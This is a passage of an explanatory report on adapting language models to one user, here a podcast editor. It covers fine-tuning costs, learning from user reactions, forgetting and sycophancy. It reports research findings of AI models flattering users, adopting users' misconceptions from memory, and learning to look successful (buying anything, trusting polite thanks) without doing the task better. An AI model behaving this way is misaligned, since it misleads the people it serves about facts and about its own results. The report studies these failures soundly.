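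The best edit raised accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, and fewer answers ran out of space. In one case, the original model had repeated the same sentence 549 times without reaching an answer. At least part of the gain therefore came from finishing more answers rather than from learning new mathematics.

The model withdrew its edit in five of the first eight sessions in which it could check its work on reserved problems. Every session started from the original weights, so the improvements did not build on one another. Smaller models in the same family did badly. One with 2 billion weights made no edit, one with 4 billion withdrew its edits after they failed, and one with 9 billion submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

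*Recursive Self-Editing* (2026) describes a way for a model to build on earlier edits to its weights. The model writes a program that changes its weights. If the change improves the model's score on problems hidden from it, the edited model writes the next program.

The podcast editor can't yet use this method to teach a model taste. Fan and colleagues gave their model practice problems with known answers, but there is no answer key for choosing the best passage in an interview. Spelling names and labelling speakers would be easier to practise, because the editor can supply the right answers.

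### What a user can do today

The simplest option is a provider's fine-tuning service, where the customer uploads pairs of inputs and desired answers and the provider trains the model on them. Google still offers one for its Gemini models, while OpenAI is closing its own.

Providers usually charge for training by the token. If a raw transcript and its edited version contain 25,000 tokens together, 100 such pairs contain 2.5 million, and training on them three times uses 7.5 million. The editor can estimate the cost before starting by multiplying that by the provider's current price. Using the fine-tuned model costs extra.

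An editor who wants to keep the transcripts private, or avoid depending on a provider, can train an adapter for an open model. Memory is the main constraint. Updating every weight with Adam, a common training method, takes roughly 16 bytes per weight, or 128 gigabytes for a model with 8 billion weights. LoRA keeps those weights fixed, which takes 16 gigabytes at two bytes each, and trains a few million added numbers, which takes less than 0.1 gigabytes more. The software also needs memory for intermediate results, which grow with the length of the passage. Compressing the fixed weights to four bits each shrinks them to 4 gigabytes, so one good graphics card can be enough. Augenstein and colleagues consider fine-tuning on phones impractical.

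Training while the model is in use takes more equipment. Fallah and colleagues trained the adapter on one H100, an expensive data-centre processor, and ran the model on another. They say a developer can connect an existing agent to CLaaS by changing one line of code, but they describe the system as a prototype.

The experiments differ widely in how much teaching material they used and who has to do the training:

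| Method | Teaching material | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Personal adapter (Tan and colleagues) | 56 to 960 past items per user, depending on the task | A separate run for each user |
| Generated adapter (Augenstein and colleagues) | 8 examples per user, after training on thousands of other users | Several hours on 32 to 128 processors, once for everyone |
| Distilled notes (Dong and colleagues) | 1,280 or 6,400 games per round | A run after each round |
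| Adapter trained during use (Fallah and colleagues) | 100 scenarios with automatic scoring | Continuous, on two H100s |

Lampinen and colleagues note that ordinary fine-tuning often requires hundreds to thousands of examples to work well. The podcast editor could reach that number by cutting transcripts into passages, as long as the model is learning something found within a passage, like sentence length or punctuation. But choosing the best part of an interview yields only one example per episode, or about 50 a year.

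Every change to the weights also requires new testing, which *Learning on the Job* (2026) lists as a drawback. An editor who tries fine-tuning should start with a frequent, tedious task such as labelling speakers. The fairest test on held-out transcripts compares the adapter with the same model given a few of the training pairs in its prompt. The best commercial model with a page of notes is also worth testing, because a small open model may still do worse, even after fine-tuning.

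## Can a user's reactions tell the model what to learn?

Fine-tuning needs examples of good answers, and a busy editor rarely writes them out. The editor is more likely to type "no, shorter", ask for the same passage again, or say nothing and move on. To learn from these reactions, a system has to infer whether its answer was good.

Cursor already turns the reactions of many programmers into rewards for one shared model. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a personal agent while its owner uses it. The agent learns from repeated requests, corrections and explicit feedback.

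### What people type after an answer

Most follow-up messages don't show whether the user liked the previous answer. For *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had a language model classify 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's GPT models. About 82% contained no clear opinion of the previous answer, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. The researchers read a sample themselves and found that most of the neutral messages were new requests. Such a request may follow a perfect answer or one the user gave up on.

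*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found feedback in more than half of the messages users sent later in a conversation. Its broader definition counts rephrasing a request or asking for a missing detail as negative feedback. A broad definition gives a system more to learn from, but also leads it to learn more false lessons. *UPSHIFT* (2026) notes that a follow-up may advance the task rather than correct the answer. For example, the editor may type "now add the timestamps" when nothing was wrong with the transcript.

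Clear verdicts can mislead too. Liu and colleagues found that users tend to praise a model for answering requests it should have refused, and Peng and colleagues found that users complain about correct refusals. Peng's team trained a reward model, which scores answers, on 186,000 reactions and corrected the labels on only 572 complaints about proper refusals. Without those corrections, the reward model preferred a proper refusal to a harmful answer 28.5% of the time, compared with 90.4% with them. Its accuracy on harmless requests was 97% instead of 72%, so it had mainly learned to score refusals low.

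Knowing what a complaint was about doesn't always help. Liu's team had a stronger model rewrite answers using users' complaints about them. Learning from the rewrites improved results on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones. In one set of conversations, a judge with access to the complaint preferred the rewrite only 48% of the time over an answer the stronger model wrote from scratch without the complaint.

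### Learning from the next message

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to learn from users' reactions without first sorting them into good and bad. A model can usually improve its answer once it has the user's complaint in its context. The paper's method, self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), measures how the complaint changes the probability of each token in the model's original answer. It then trains the model to answer as if it had known about the complaint from the start.

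Let x be the conversation before the answer, y the answer, and o the user's next message. The software runs the same model over y twice. The first run has only x as context. The second also has o, with an instruction to use this future message as a guide. For each token yᵢ, the software compares the two results:

Aᵢ = log p(yᵢ | x, o, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁) − log p(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

If Aᵢ is positive, the user's message makes the token more likely, and training raises its probability. If Aᵢ is negative, training lowers it.

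In one of the paper's examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user replies "I said YES or NO only". Suppose the model gave "YES" a 70% probability, and gives it 72% with the complaint in its context, since the user objected only to the format. Then A is log(0.72/0.70), or about 0.03, so training hardly changes that token's probability.

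After "YES", the model could either stop or write a comma. Suppose it gives the comma 60% and stopping 40%, but gives the comma 3% once the complaint is in its context. For the comma, A is log(0.03/0.60), or about −3. The slope of the comma's log-probability is 0.4 with respect to its own score and −0.4 with respect to the score for stopping. With a step size of 0.5, the comma's score changes by 0.5 × (−3) × 0.4 = −0.6, and the score for stopping rises by 0.6. The probability of the comma falls from 60% to about 31%, so the model is more likely to stop after "YES" next time, even without the complaint in its context.

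On average, these updates amount to the distillation that Dong and colleagues used, with the user's message in place of the notes.

SDPO also works when a user's next message contains no feedback on the response. When a user asked for an email and then typed "What is 27*4?", the values of A were close to zero throughout the email, so the model would have learned almost nothing from the exchange.

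The theory behind the method is less convincing than the example. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that SDPO increases the user's hidden satisfaction under idealised assumptions, one of which is that the model updates by Bayes' rule:

p(y | x, o) ∝ p(y | x) × p(o | x, y)

Taken literally, this rule gives the wrong result for complaints. The answers most likely to provoke "I said YES or NO only" are the ones that broke the instruction, so the complaint would make those answers more probable. In practice, the instruction to use the message as a guide pushes their probability down. The case for SDPO therefore depends on its experimental results.

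### Results with real conversations and simulated users

The researchers trained four open models on 14,000 real conversations, which contained about 50,000 pairs of an answer and a follow-up. The conversations came from a part of WildChat that other researchers had filtered for signs of feedback. Older GPT models had written the answers, so the four models were learning from reactions to other models' work.

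| Test | Qwen3-8B before → after | Qwen3-4B before → after |
|---|---|---|
| General requests (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 49.3 → 51.9 | 37.9 → 46.1 |
| Following exact instructions (IFEval) | 83.9 → 85.0 | 81.9 → 83.2 |
| Hard mathematics and coding (ArenaHard-v2) | 14.0 → 15.5 | 9.0 → 7.8 |
| Creative writing (ArenaHard-v2) | 13.7 → 16.2 | 8.0 → 7.9 |
| Knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-Pro) | 62.5 → 63.3 | 58.1 → 58.0 |

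The fall from 9.0 to 7.8 was the only decline of more than 0.1 points in any of the four models. The gains were mostly small, but they came from the users' reactions and not from imitating the old answers. When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B to copy those answers, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9. Qwen3-8B improved less when it was trained on 14,000 randomly picked conversations instead of filtered ones, and its score on hard mathematics and coding fell from 14.0 to 13.4.

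These models learned from thousands of people at once. To test whether SDPO can learn one person's preferences, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B on interactions with a simulated user, played by Qwen3-8B, who wanted concise, casual, beginner-friendly summaries. The trained model beat its original version in more than 85% of comparisons after 50 interactions and in more than 95% after 200. When the simulated user switched to the opposite preferences after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted. In a longer test, Qwen3-8B learned three compatible preferences one after another without losing the earlier ones.

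The comparisons measured only style, and the judge had instructions to ignore factual accuracy, so a summary could have become friendlier and less accurate without losing points. The simulated user also commented on its preferences after every answer. If a real user gave a verdict in only 18% of messages, as in WildChat, collecting 50 verdicts would take about 280 exchanges. The untrained model did well when its prompt described the user's preferences in full, although the trained model matched or beat it. An editor who can describe a preference may therefore get most of the benefit by writing it in the prompt.

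### Small models that train every night

In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) tested how a model changes when it learns from its own work day after day. The main experiments used Qwen3-0.6B, a model small enough for a phone, in the simulated online shop WebShop. Each day the model tried 30 shopping tasks, and a simulated user reacted after each one. A judge chose which attempts were good enough to learn from, and overnight the software trained an adapter to repeat them. The next morning's exam had 50 held-out tasks. Kongsilp calls each series of days a life and ran 127 lives, lasting up to a year.

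The first experiment compared five ways of choosing lessons, with five lives for each. The exam is scored from 0 to 100, and the model started at about 13.

| What decided which attempts to learn from | Average score on day 7 | Average score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| The true outcome of the purchase | 62 | 63 |
| The user's verdict, read without error | – | 42 |
| The model's own judgement | 55 | 27 |
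| The model's own judgement, with the user's words | 45 | 23 |
| Nothing (no training) | – | 14 |

A model that judged its own work learned quickly and then lost most of what it had gained, a decline that a one-week test would have missed.

To find out whether models that judged themselves with the user's words would recover, Kongsilp ran five of them for a year. Their scores peaked at 52 around day 6 and fell back to 15 by day 14. By the end of the year they averaged 5, and three of the five scored zero. The one model that learned from true outcomes for a year finished at 61. Changing the adapter's design did not prevent the decline. In 14-day tests of four designs, including some that froze older parts to protect what the model had learned, scores fell after the first week for every design.

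The shopping scores overstate how much the models learned. Before training, the model bought something in only 19% of exam tasks and usually ran out of steps while browsing. After two weeks of learning from true outcomes, it bought something in 99% of them. But its purchases matched the requests no better, scoring 67 out of 100 before training and 63 after. The model had learned to press "Buy Now", and the models that collapsed had stopped pressing it. A podcast model that learned this way might always deliver a highlight without getting better at choosing one.

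The comparison between judges also has a flaw. When any judge other than the true outcome rejected an attempt, the model could try again, and the software trained it on the difference between the two attempts. Models that learned from true outcomes got no retries, so some of the gap may come from this extra training.

### When politeness looks like success

Kongsilp then had a separate small model judge the shopping model from the user's reactions. The judge received the request, the user's words and the type of move the user made next, but nothing about the shopping model's work. The judge's weights stayed fixed while the shopping model learned, so the shopping model could not change how it was judged.

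Version 1 of this reader learned from reactions that Peng and colleagues had labelled. It worked fairly well with simulated users who reacted plainly, staying silent or using a fixed sentence for each outcome. Four of the five lives scored between 34 and 59 on day 14, although each had learned from at most seven attempts. The fifth learned from no attempts and scored 6. However, Version 1 wrongly classified "Thank you so much for trying! I'll look on my own" as full praise.

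Kongsilp then tested more realistic simulated users, some of whom gave up politely, answered vaguely or moved on without comment. Version 2 of the reader had learned from a larger model's labels, including labels for invented examples of sarcasm and polite disappointment. Two of its five lives reached 55 and 57, close to the results with true outcomes. The other three fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night and never recovered.

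Each of those three had learned from users who gave up politely. One shopper wanted men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60, and the model bought nothing. The shopper replied, "That's perfectly fine, thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left. The reader gave this reply the top score with 92% confidence, and the shopping model trained on the failed attempt overnight.

Version 3 first checks whether the reaction is a clear verdict on the result, and scores it only if it is. Sarcasm, silence and thanks for the effort therefore go unscored. On recorded reactions, it classified 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints as successes, compared with 15.8% for version 2. It also missed more real approval, recognising 59% of plain acceptances, compared with 70% for version 2. The test somewhat favoured version 3, because Kongsilp had built it after studying version 2's failures, and its labelling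 guide included a reaction almost identical to the loafer shopper's.

With version 3, four of five lives scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, while models that learned from true outcomes averaged 63. The fifth collapsed after learning from a single give-up on the first night. Across all three versions, seven of the 20 lives learned from a failed attempt on the first night, and six of those seven ended at 3 or below. A reader accepted at most six attempts that night, so one failed attempt could make up much of the training.

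The four successful lives then declined, scoring 36 to 44 on day 30 and 9 to 22 on day 60, no better than models that judged themselves. Models that learned from true outcomes still averaged 62. Only 2% to 10% of the four lives' lessons were failures, but they had only about two lessons a day, compared with 20 or 21 for the models that learned from true outcomes.

Scarce lessons may explain the fading, but Kongsilp did not establish the cause. With version 1, models that had even fewer lessons kept their gains for two weeks, though nobody ran them for 60 days. Giving a model only two lessons a day, chosen by true outcome, would help show whether scarcity is the cause.

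Using a larger model to read the reactions might not solve the politeness problem either. The 32-billion-parameter model that labelled version 3's training data misread half of the sarcastic and politely unhappy reactions it had written itself.

### When the user cannot see the result

Shoppers in these tests always knew whether they had the right product. Kongsilp's last experiment used τ²-bench, a successor to the customer-service test τ-bench. Customers in τ²-bench can't see the company's database and can't tell when an agent wrongly reports a booking as cancelled.

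Version 3 read these customers' words correctly, but the customers were often grateful when the agent had failed. One asked the agent to cancel all their upcoming flights. The agent didn't complete the task, but the customer replied that everything was perfect. The agent had failed in 80% of the conversations that the reader accepted as lessons.

After 30 days of learning from such reactions, the larger of the two models tested, with 1.7 billion weights, completed 4% of exam tasks, down from 23%. On airline tasks, its completion rate fell from 25% to 2%. The 0.6-billion-weight model's rate fell less, from 21% to 15%.

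Learning from true outcomes also lowered the larger model's overall score, from 23% to 13%. About three quarters of its correct lessons came from airline tasks, where it succeeded most often. Its airline score rose from 28% to 35%, while its score on phone support, which it never practised, fell from 32% to 10%. Each condition had only three lives and the exams were small, so only the large changes mean much. Correct lessons may narrow a model's abilities if most of them come from one kind of work.

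Bayes' rule shows why a better reader could not have rescued the models that learned from reactions. How much a thank-you reveals depends on how often it follows success and how often it follows failure:

odds of success after thanks = odds before × P(thanks | success) / P(thanks | failure)

In conversations that Kongsilp recorded before any training, the reader found approval after 50% of completed retail tasks and 6% of failed ones, so approval was about eight times as likely after a completed task. If 10% of retail tasks succeed, a task followed by approval has about a 48% chance of having succeeded. For airline tasks, the reader found approval after 6% of completed tasks and 30% of failed ones, so approval was about five times as likely after a failed task. If 30% of airline tasks succeed, a task followed by approval has about an 8% chance of having succeeded.

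Thanks from an airline customer were a sign of failure, perhaps because some airline requests should be refused and few customers are pleased by a refusal.

If a customer would react the same way to success and failure, for example because they can't tell which occurred, the ratio is 1 and no reader can infer the result from the reaction. SDPO has the same limit, because the user's message is the only new information in its second run. Training on that message might make an airline agent sound more reassuring, but the message can't reveal that the booking is still in the database.

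### What the editor's reactions can teach

Reactions are most informative about preferences, such as how long a sentence should be, because the editor decides what counts as success on these.

Shao, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Personalization*, tested this kind of learning with real people. Their desktop assistant, Coco, watches the screen and decides when to offer help. Ten people used it for a week. A thumbs-up counted as a success (TP), a thumbs-down or dismissal as an unwanted offer (FP), and a request for help while Coco was silent as a missed opportunity (FN). The researchers combined these into a single score:

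F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Five welcome offers, five unwanted ones and four missed opportunities give a score of 10/19, or about 0.53. Coco's average rose from 0.199 to 0.515 over the week. It learned by rewriting its own prompt, with no change to its weights. One of the researchers, who also used Coco for a week, found that it had learned to help when a "TODO" was being filled in but to stay quiet while the user reviewed the whole document. All ten participants had the version that adapts, so some of the improvement may have come from people getting used to it.

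Facts are harder to learn from reactions because the editor can correct only the mistakes they notice. The editor knows how Katharyn spells her name and will object to "Catherine". But if the guest said "fifteen" and the transcript has "fifty", the sentence still reads well. An editor who doesn't check the recording may type "perfect", and a system that learns from reactions will treat the mistake as part of a good answer. The system needs to check facts against a source, such as the audio or the guest's own corrections.

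Skills combine both problems. The editor's reaction to a highlight shows whether the editor likes it, but the aim is to find the passage that listeners will care about. A model could learn to predict the editor's choices very accurately and still repeat the editor's mistakes. Listening figures could reveal some of those mistakes, but only after the episode is out. Kongsilp likewise suggests learning from later actions, such as returned purchases and cancelled bookings, because people don't return or cancel things to be polite. A system that learns only from approval may also become sycophantic, telling the editor what he or she wants to hear.

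Software can reduce the guesswork by collecting clearer verdicts. In Feng, Gan and colleagues' *Jev-DLC* (2026), the model picks from a list of options, and the user either accepts the choice or names a better one. The system stores the result in at most 324 bytes per user and doesn't change the model's weights. On a series of repeated choices, it was right 44.8% of the time, compared with 39.4% without learning and 42.4% when the model had the user's four most recent choices in its prompt. After at least two earlier verdicts, it was right 56.1% of the time, about 7.5 points ahead of the best alternative at that stage. An editor could use something similar to choose among five candidate highlights, but not to correct a whole transcript.

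### How widely to apply a correction

Even a clear, well-informed correction may apply only to the job at hand. If the editor says "cut the jokes" about an interview with a grieving guest, a model that learns to cut jokes everywhere will wrongly remove them from the next interview with a comedian. SDPO doesn't resolve how widely a correction should apply. When a user asked for an email in a more formal tone, the method penalised words such as "Hey" and "Quick". This may help with later work emails, but the message didn't show whether the user wanted the same tone in a note to a friend.

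Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, try to match each change to the range of tasks it should affect. Their system, SLIFT, first splits a user's message into separate points and compares each with the original request. Let V(x) be the set of all answers that fully satisfy request x, and V(x; c) the answers in that set that also satisfy point c. The system sorts the points as follows:

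- Fix: V(x; c) = V(x). Every fully correct answer already has to satisfy the point.
- Spec: V(x; c) is a smaller, non-empty part of V(x). The point is compatible with the request, but an answer can be correct without it.
- Null: the point gives no reliable direction for improving the answer, for example because it is vague, contradicts the request or asks for something else.

Suppose the editor asks for a clean transcript of at most 3,000 words, and replies to the draft, "It's 4,000 words, the sentences are too long, and can you write a post about the episode?" The comment about the word count is a Fix, because the original request included the limit. The comment about long sentences is a Spec, and the request for a post is a Null.

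SLIFT trains two adapters. The first learns the Fixes through a version of SDPO, so that they become part of the model's normal behaviour. An extra penalty discourages drift from the original model. The second learns from the Specs. It reads the request and the finished draft, then either leaves the draft alone or suggests a change, which the model makes in a single revision. SLIFT doesn't learn from Nulls.

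In a sample of real user feedback, Qwen3-8B labelled 19% of the points as Fixes, 43% as Specs and 38% as Nulls. By this measure, only about a fifth of the points justified a change to the model's normal behaviour.

On MemoryBench, a test of learning from simulated feedback, the system did better than SDPO, which treats the whole message as one lesson:

| Model | No learning | SDPO | SLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
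| Qwen3-8B | 49.2 | 49.6 | 55.9 |
| Ministral3-14B | 49.8 | 48.7 | 53.2 |

Li and colleagues then removed parts of the system to see which mattered. Sending Fixes and Specs through the same adapter reduced Ministral's score from 53.2 to 51.1, and sorting the points without reference to the original request reduced it to 50.7. The largest effect was in a version trained on real feedback, where accuracy at following exact instructions fell from 69.7% to 57.6% when the second adapter had no examples of drafts it should leave alone. A model that learns only from requests for changes can start making unwanted changes. In the complete system, the second adapter changed fewer than 20% of answers in every test.

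Real feedback was also less useful than simulated feedback. The researchers used a language model to check whether the first piece of feedback on each task was relevant, specific, and clear about what was wrong and how to fix it. The feedback met these criteria in 97.0% of tasks with simulated feedback but only 50.4% of tasks with real feedback. A system that learns well from simulated users may therefore learn more slowly from a real editor.

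SLIFT's categories also don't fully suit a single user. The editor wants short sentences in every transcript, but a transcript can be correct without them, so the system treats the preference as optional. Its second adapter should act only on clues in the request and the draft, so the editor might have to keep asking for short sentences. A system for one person would need to distinguish what the task requires from what this user always wants. One message is often too little evidence, since "Shorter sentences, please" could be about one rambling guest or the whole show.

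The editor can supply the missing information by adding a few words. "Use short sentences in every episode of this show" makes the scope clear, as does "cut the jokes, but only in this interview". Saying what the approval covers also helps. "The opening is good, but I haven't checked the names" lets the system learn from the opening without treating the names as approved.

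## What can go wrong when a model is shaped by one user?

A model can learn exactly what the editor meant to teach and still get worse at something else. An editor who checks only podcast transcripts wouldn't notice if the model got worse at arithmetic or started agreeing too readily with the editor's mistakes.

### Why new lessons overwrite old ones

Fine-tuning on a new task can damage old abilities because the usual measure of error doesn't penalise worse results on other tasks. Transformer notes that researchers first saw this effect, called catastrophic forgetting, in tiny networks more than 35 years ago.

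Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, reproduced forgetting in a very small language model. The model learned to add three-digit numbers, then to reverse digits, then to sort them, and finally to do a variant of addition. Learning each new task wiped out its accuracy on the earlier ones. The researchers eliminated the forgetting with replay, which means mixing old material into the new training data. Before each new task, they saved a copy of the model and had it generate examples of the earlier tasks, then trained the model on those examples alongside the new ones.

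Replay changes what training tries to minimise:

L = L(new) + λ L(replay)

L(new) is the error on the new lesson, L(replay) measures how far the model's predictions on old material have moved, and λ is the weight given to L(replay). Suppose an adjustment would lower L(new) by 0.5 and raise L(replay) by 0.1. Ordinary fine-tuning, where λ is 0, would make that adjustment. If λ is 10, the adjustment would raise the total, L(new) + λL(replay), by 0.5, so training would have to lower the error on the new lesson with a different adjustment.

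*Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) calls replay the most effective remedy for forgetting but says that a model's original training data is rarely available. Marek and colleagues found that the model can generate a substitute. When they gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model, only the marker that begins a document, it wrote text like its training data. They then taught it Verilog, a language for designing computer hardware, while penalising any change in its predictions on such text, and it forgot almost nothing. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes replay on a much larger open model, using both original data and generated text meant to preserve abilities such as reasoning.

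Replay works less well when a model has little spare capacity. Marek and colleagues found that a model with 6 million weights, trained on 20 tokens of English per weight, could then learn Spanish without getting worse at English. After 17,000 tokens per weight, it could not learn Spanish without losing some of its English. Developers often train small models for a very long time because small models are cheap to run, so the kind of model an editor can fine-tune at home may be one with little spare capacity.

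Evidence conflicts on whether adapters such as LoRA, which leave the original weights fixed, reduce forgetting. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* says LoRA forgets less but learns the new task less well. In Marek and colleagues' mathematics experiment, LoRA learned less and forgot more. *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026) found the same when teaching clinical guidelines. On its smaller training set, average scores on unrelated tests fell by 6.0 points with LoRA, 1.9 with ordinary fine-tuning and 1.4 with replay. Replay hardly helped on the larger set.

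An adapter changes the model's output on every task while it is switched on, so the model can still forget. The damage is reversible, though, because the editor can use the adapter for podcast transcripts and switch it off for everything else.

### Learning from the model's own answers

The choice of training answers also affects how much a model forgets. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared fine-tuning on supplied answers with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries its own answers and a program rewards the correct ones. They trained dozens of versions of a small Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry and the use of software tools. When the two methods did equally well on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved much more of the model's earlier ability.

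Their explanation starts from the fact that many tasks have more than one right answer. Suppose a model tidies a passage in one of three ways. It produces version A 60% of the time, and the editor rejects it. It produces B 30% of the time and C 10%, and both are fine. Rewarding acceptable answers removes A and keeps B and C in the same proportion, so B rises to 75% and C to 25%. But if the editor's file of examples always contains C, fine-tuning pushes C towards 100%. Either way the editor gets an acceptable passage, but copying the file changes the model more. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which earlier measured the gap between a student and its teacher, shows by how much:

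rewarding acceptable answers: 0.75 log(0.75/0.30) + 0.25 log(0.25/0.10) ≈ 0.92

copying the file: 1 × log(1/0.10) ≈ 2.30

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, of all the ways to make a model always answer correctly, keeping only its own correct answers gives the smallest divergence from the original model. They also found that divergence on the new task predicts forgetting. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition network and 71% in language models. The best predictor reverses the order of the two models in the proof's divergence formula, but the proof's order did nearly as well in the small network. The size of the weight change explained at most 58% of the variation in that network.

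The advantage seems to come from the training answers rather than reinforcement learning itself. When the researchers fine-tuned the small network on answers chosen to minimize the divergence, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found that a model could avoid much of the forgetting by generating new training answers at the start of each pass through the data.

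The podcast editor has edited transcripts but no program to score new ones. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for this situation. As in the distillation of notes described earlier, one copy of the model teaches another, but here the teacher sees a worked example for each request. On requests to use software tools, a Qwen model with 7 billion weights was right 42% of the time without the example and every time with it, so the copy that saw the example could teach the one that didn't. The researchers then trained one model on chemistry, tool use and medicine in turn. With self-distillation it kept each skill, while with ordinary fine-tuning each skill declined once training on the next began.

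Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, argue that the settings of ordinary fine-tuning deserve much of the blame. They compared two runs on tool use. The run with smaller training steps, and fewer examples per step, scored one percentage point lower on the new task but kept nine points more of the model's earlier performance. They then chose settings for each method by adding the gain on the new task to the change in earlier abilities:

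| New task | Method | Gain on the new task | Loss on earlier abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | Ordinary fine-tuning | 34.6 points | 1.4 points |
| Chemistry questions | Self-distillation | 37.0 points | 3.2 points |
| US bar exam questions | Ordinary fine-tuning | 23.3 points | 9.9 points |
| US bar exam questions | Self-distillation | 26.7 points | 5.4 points |

The methods perform about equally on chemistry, but self-distillation is clearly better on law. Careless settings may not explain the whole disagreement, since *RL's Razor* also compared many settings, though on a smaller model. A user who has only edited examples can reasonably start with ordinary fine-tuning in small steps, provided someone tests the resulting model on other tasks.

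That test matters because forgetting may not be visible during training. Joshi and colleagues tracked the error on the new task and the movement of the weights, and neither measure distinguished the runs with severe forgetting from the others. Most of the damage was to tasks where the model has to write something, such as code, mathematical solutions and refusals of harmful requests. Multiple-choice scores held up comparatively well, so a multiple-choice test would have missed most of the damage.

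Full testing is expensive, but a shorter version may be enough to choose settings. Tests of general knowledge, mathematics and refusal of harmful requests led to the same choices as the full set of nine categories. An editor who fine-tunes an open model could run those three tests alongside the held-out transcripts, because even correct lessons can narrow a model, as they did with Kongsilp's customer-service agent.

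### Why personalised models agree too much

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. In a small trial, users liked the new model. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release and trusted the trial. It began restoring the old version three days after completing the release.

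Later research suggests that people's preferences are only part of the problem. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, count agreement as sycophantic only when the user's claim called for correction or doubt. They examined three datasets of human choices between answers. In the dataset with the strongest preference for agreement, people preferred the more agreeable answer 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9%. The preference was often strongest when the user was right, which is when a model should agree.

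The researchers also trained a small model using scores from an AI judge. The model agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time when the judge's instructions emphasised qualities such as supportiveness, compared with 36.9% when they emphasised the opposite. The researchers chose qualities that seemed likely to cause problems, so randomly chosen ones would probably have a smaller effect.

Telling a model about the user had a larger effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues sent 14 models thousands of messages designed to invite agreement, with and without a paragraph describing the invented user sending them. The description raised inappropriate agreement in every model, by seven percentage points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A description of somebody else made little difference, so the extra text alone wasn't the cause. The effect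 shrank to about four points when 32,000 tokens of technical conversation separated the description from the message.

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested models with real users' chat histories. For two weeks, 38 students used a chatbot for their ordinary requests. The researchers then asked several models for advice on ten situations from a Reddit forum, in all of which readers had judged the writer to be at fault. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

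| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with the full history | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | Not significant |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

For three of the five models, a short profile based on the conversations did more harm than the conversations themselves, perhaps partly because the profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer. GPT-5.1's result suggests that the problem is avoidable, at least on this kind of question.

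*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason why condensed notes might be worse. Suppose the editor says that a guest got the unemployment rate wrong, and the model explains that the guest was right. A memory system may save the editor's claim and drop the explanation. Weeks later, the model could rely on that claim and change an accurate figure in another transcript.

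In one study, researchers simulated conversations in which a user expressed a misconception, then tested the model on a related question. Among questions the model answered correctly without any context, they counted how often it switched to the user's wrong answer. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7% of the time when it had the full conversation. With notes from three commercial memory systems, it switched 41.2% (Mem0), 34.3% (MemOS) and 18.1% (Zep) of the time. On science and medicine, the rate rose only from 1.1% to between 2.6% and 3.7%. The risk for an editor is therefore greater on questions of judgement, such as whether a cut is fair to the guest, than on textbook facts.

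Criticism from the assistant didn't always stop models from adopting a user's mistake later. With Mem0, they adopted it about as often when the assistant had criticised it (42.1%) as when the assistant had supported it (43.7%). When the user admitted the mistake, the rate fell to 6.9%. An editor who realises the model was right is therefore better off typing "you're right, the guest had the correct figure" than just moving on.

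Bensal and colleagues tried several remedies with Mem0. Warning the model that its notes might contain misconceptions reduced switching on moral questions from 41.0% to 26.5%. Replacing the notes with a summary of what both sides had said reduced it to 12.8%, and the model recalled facts slightly better than before. However, the summaries could not take in new information, so they would accumulate contradictions over time.

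Turning memory off would also lose its benefits, because notes of a user's correct beliefs helped models fix most of their wrong answers to the moral questions. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) therefore tests whether a model correctly chooses to use, ignore, limit or update a memory. *OP-Bench* (2026) includes questions about memories that don't exist. For example, an editor might write "as I told you last month, we always cut the laughter" when no such conversation took place, and a sycophantic model would accept the claim.

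*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a median failure rate of 97% for memory-related sycophancy across 18 models. The researchers used a search program to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail. The figure shows that such failures are easy to find, but an ordinary user would encounter them much less often.

### When a narrow lesson changes the model's character

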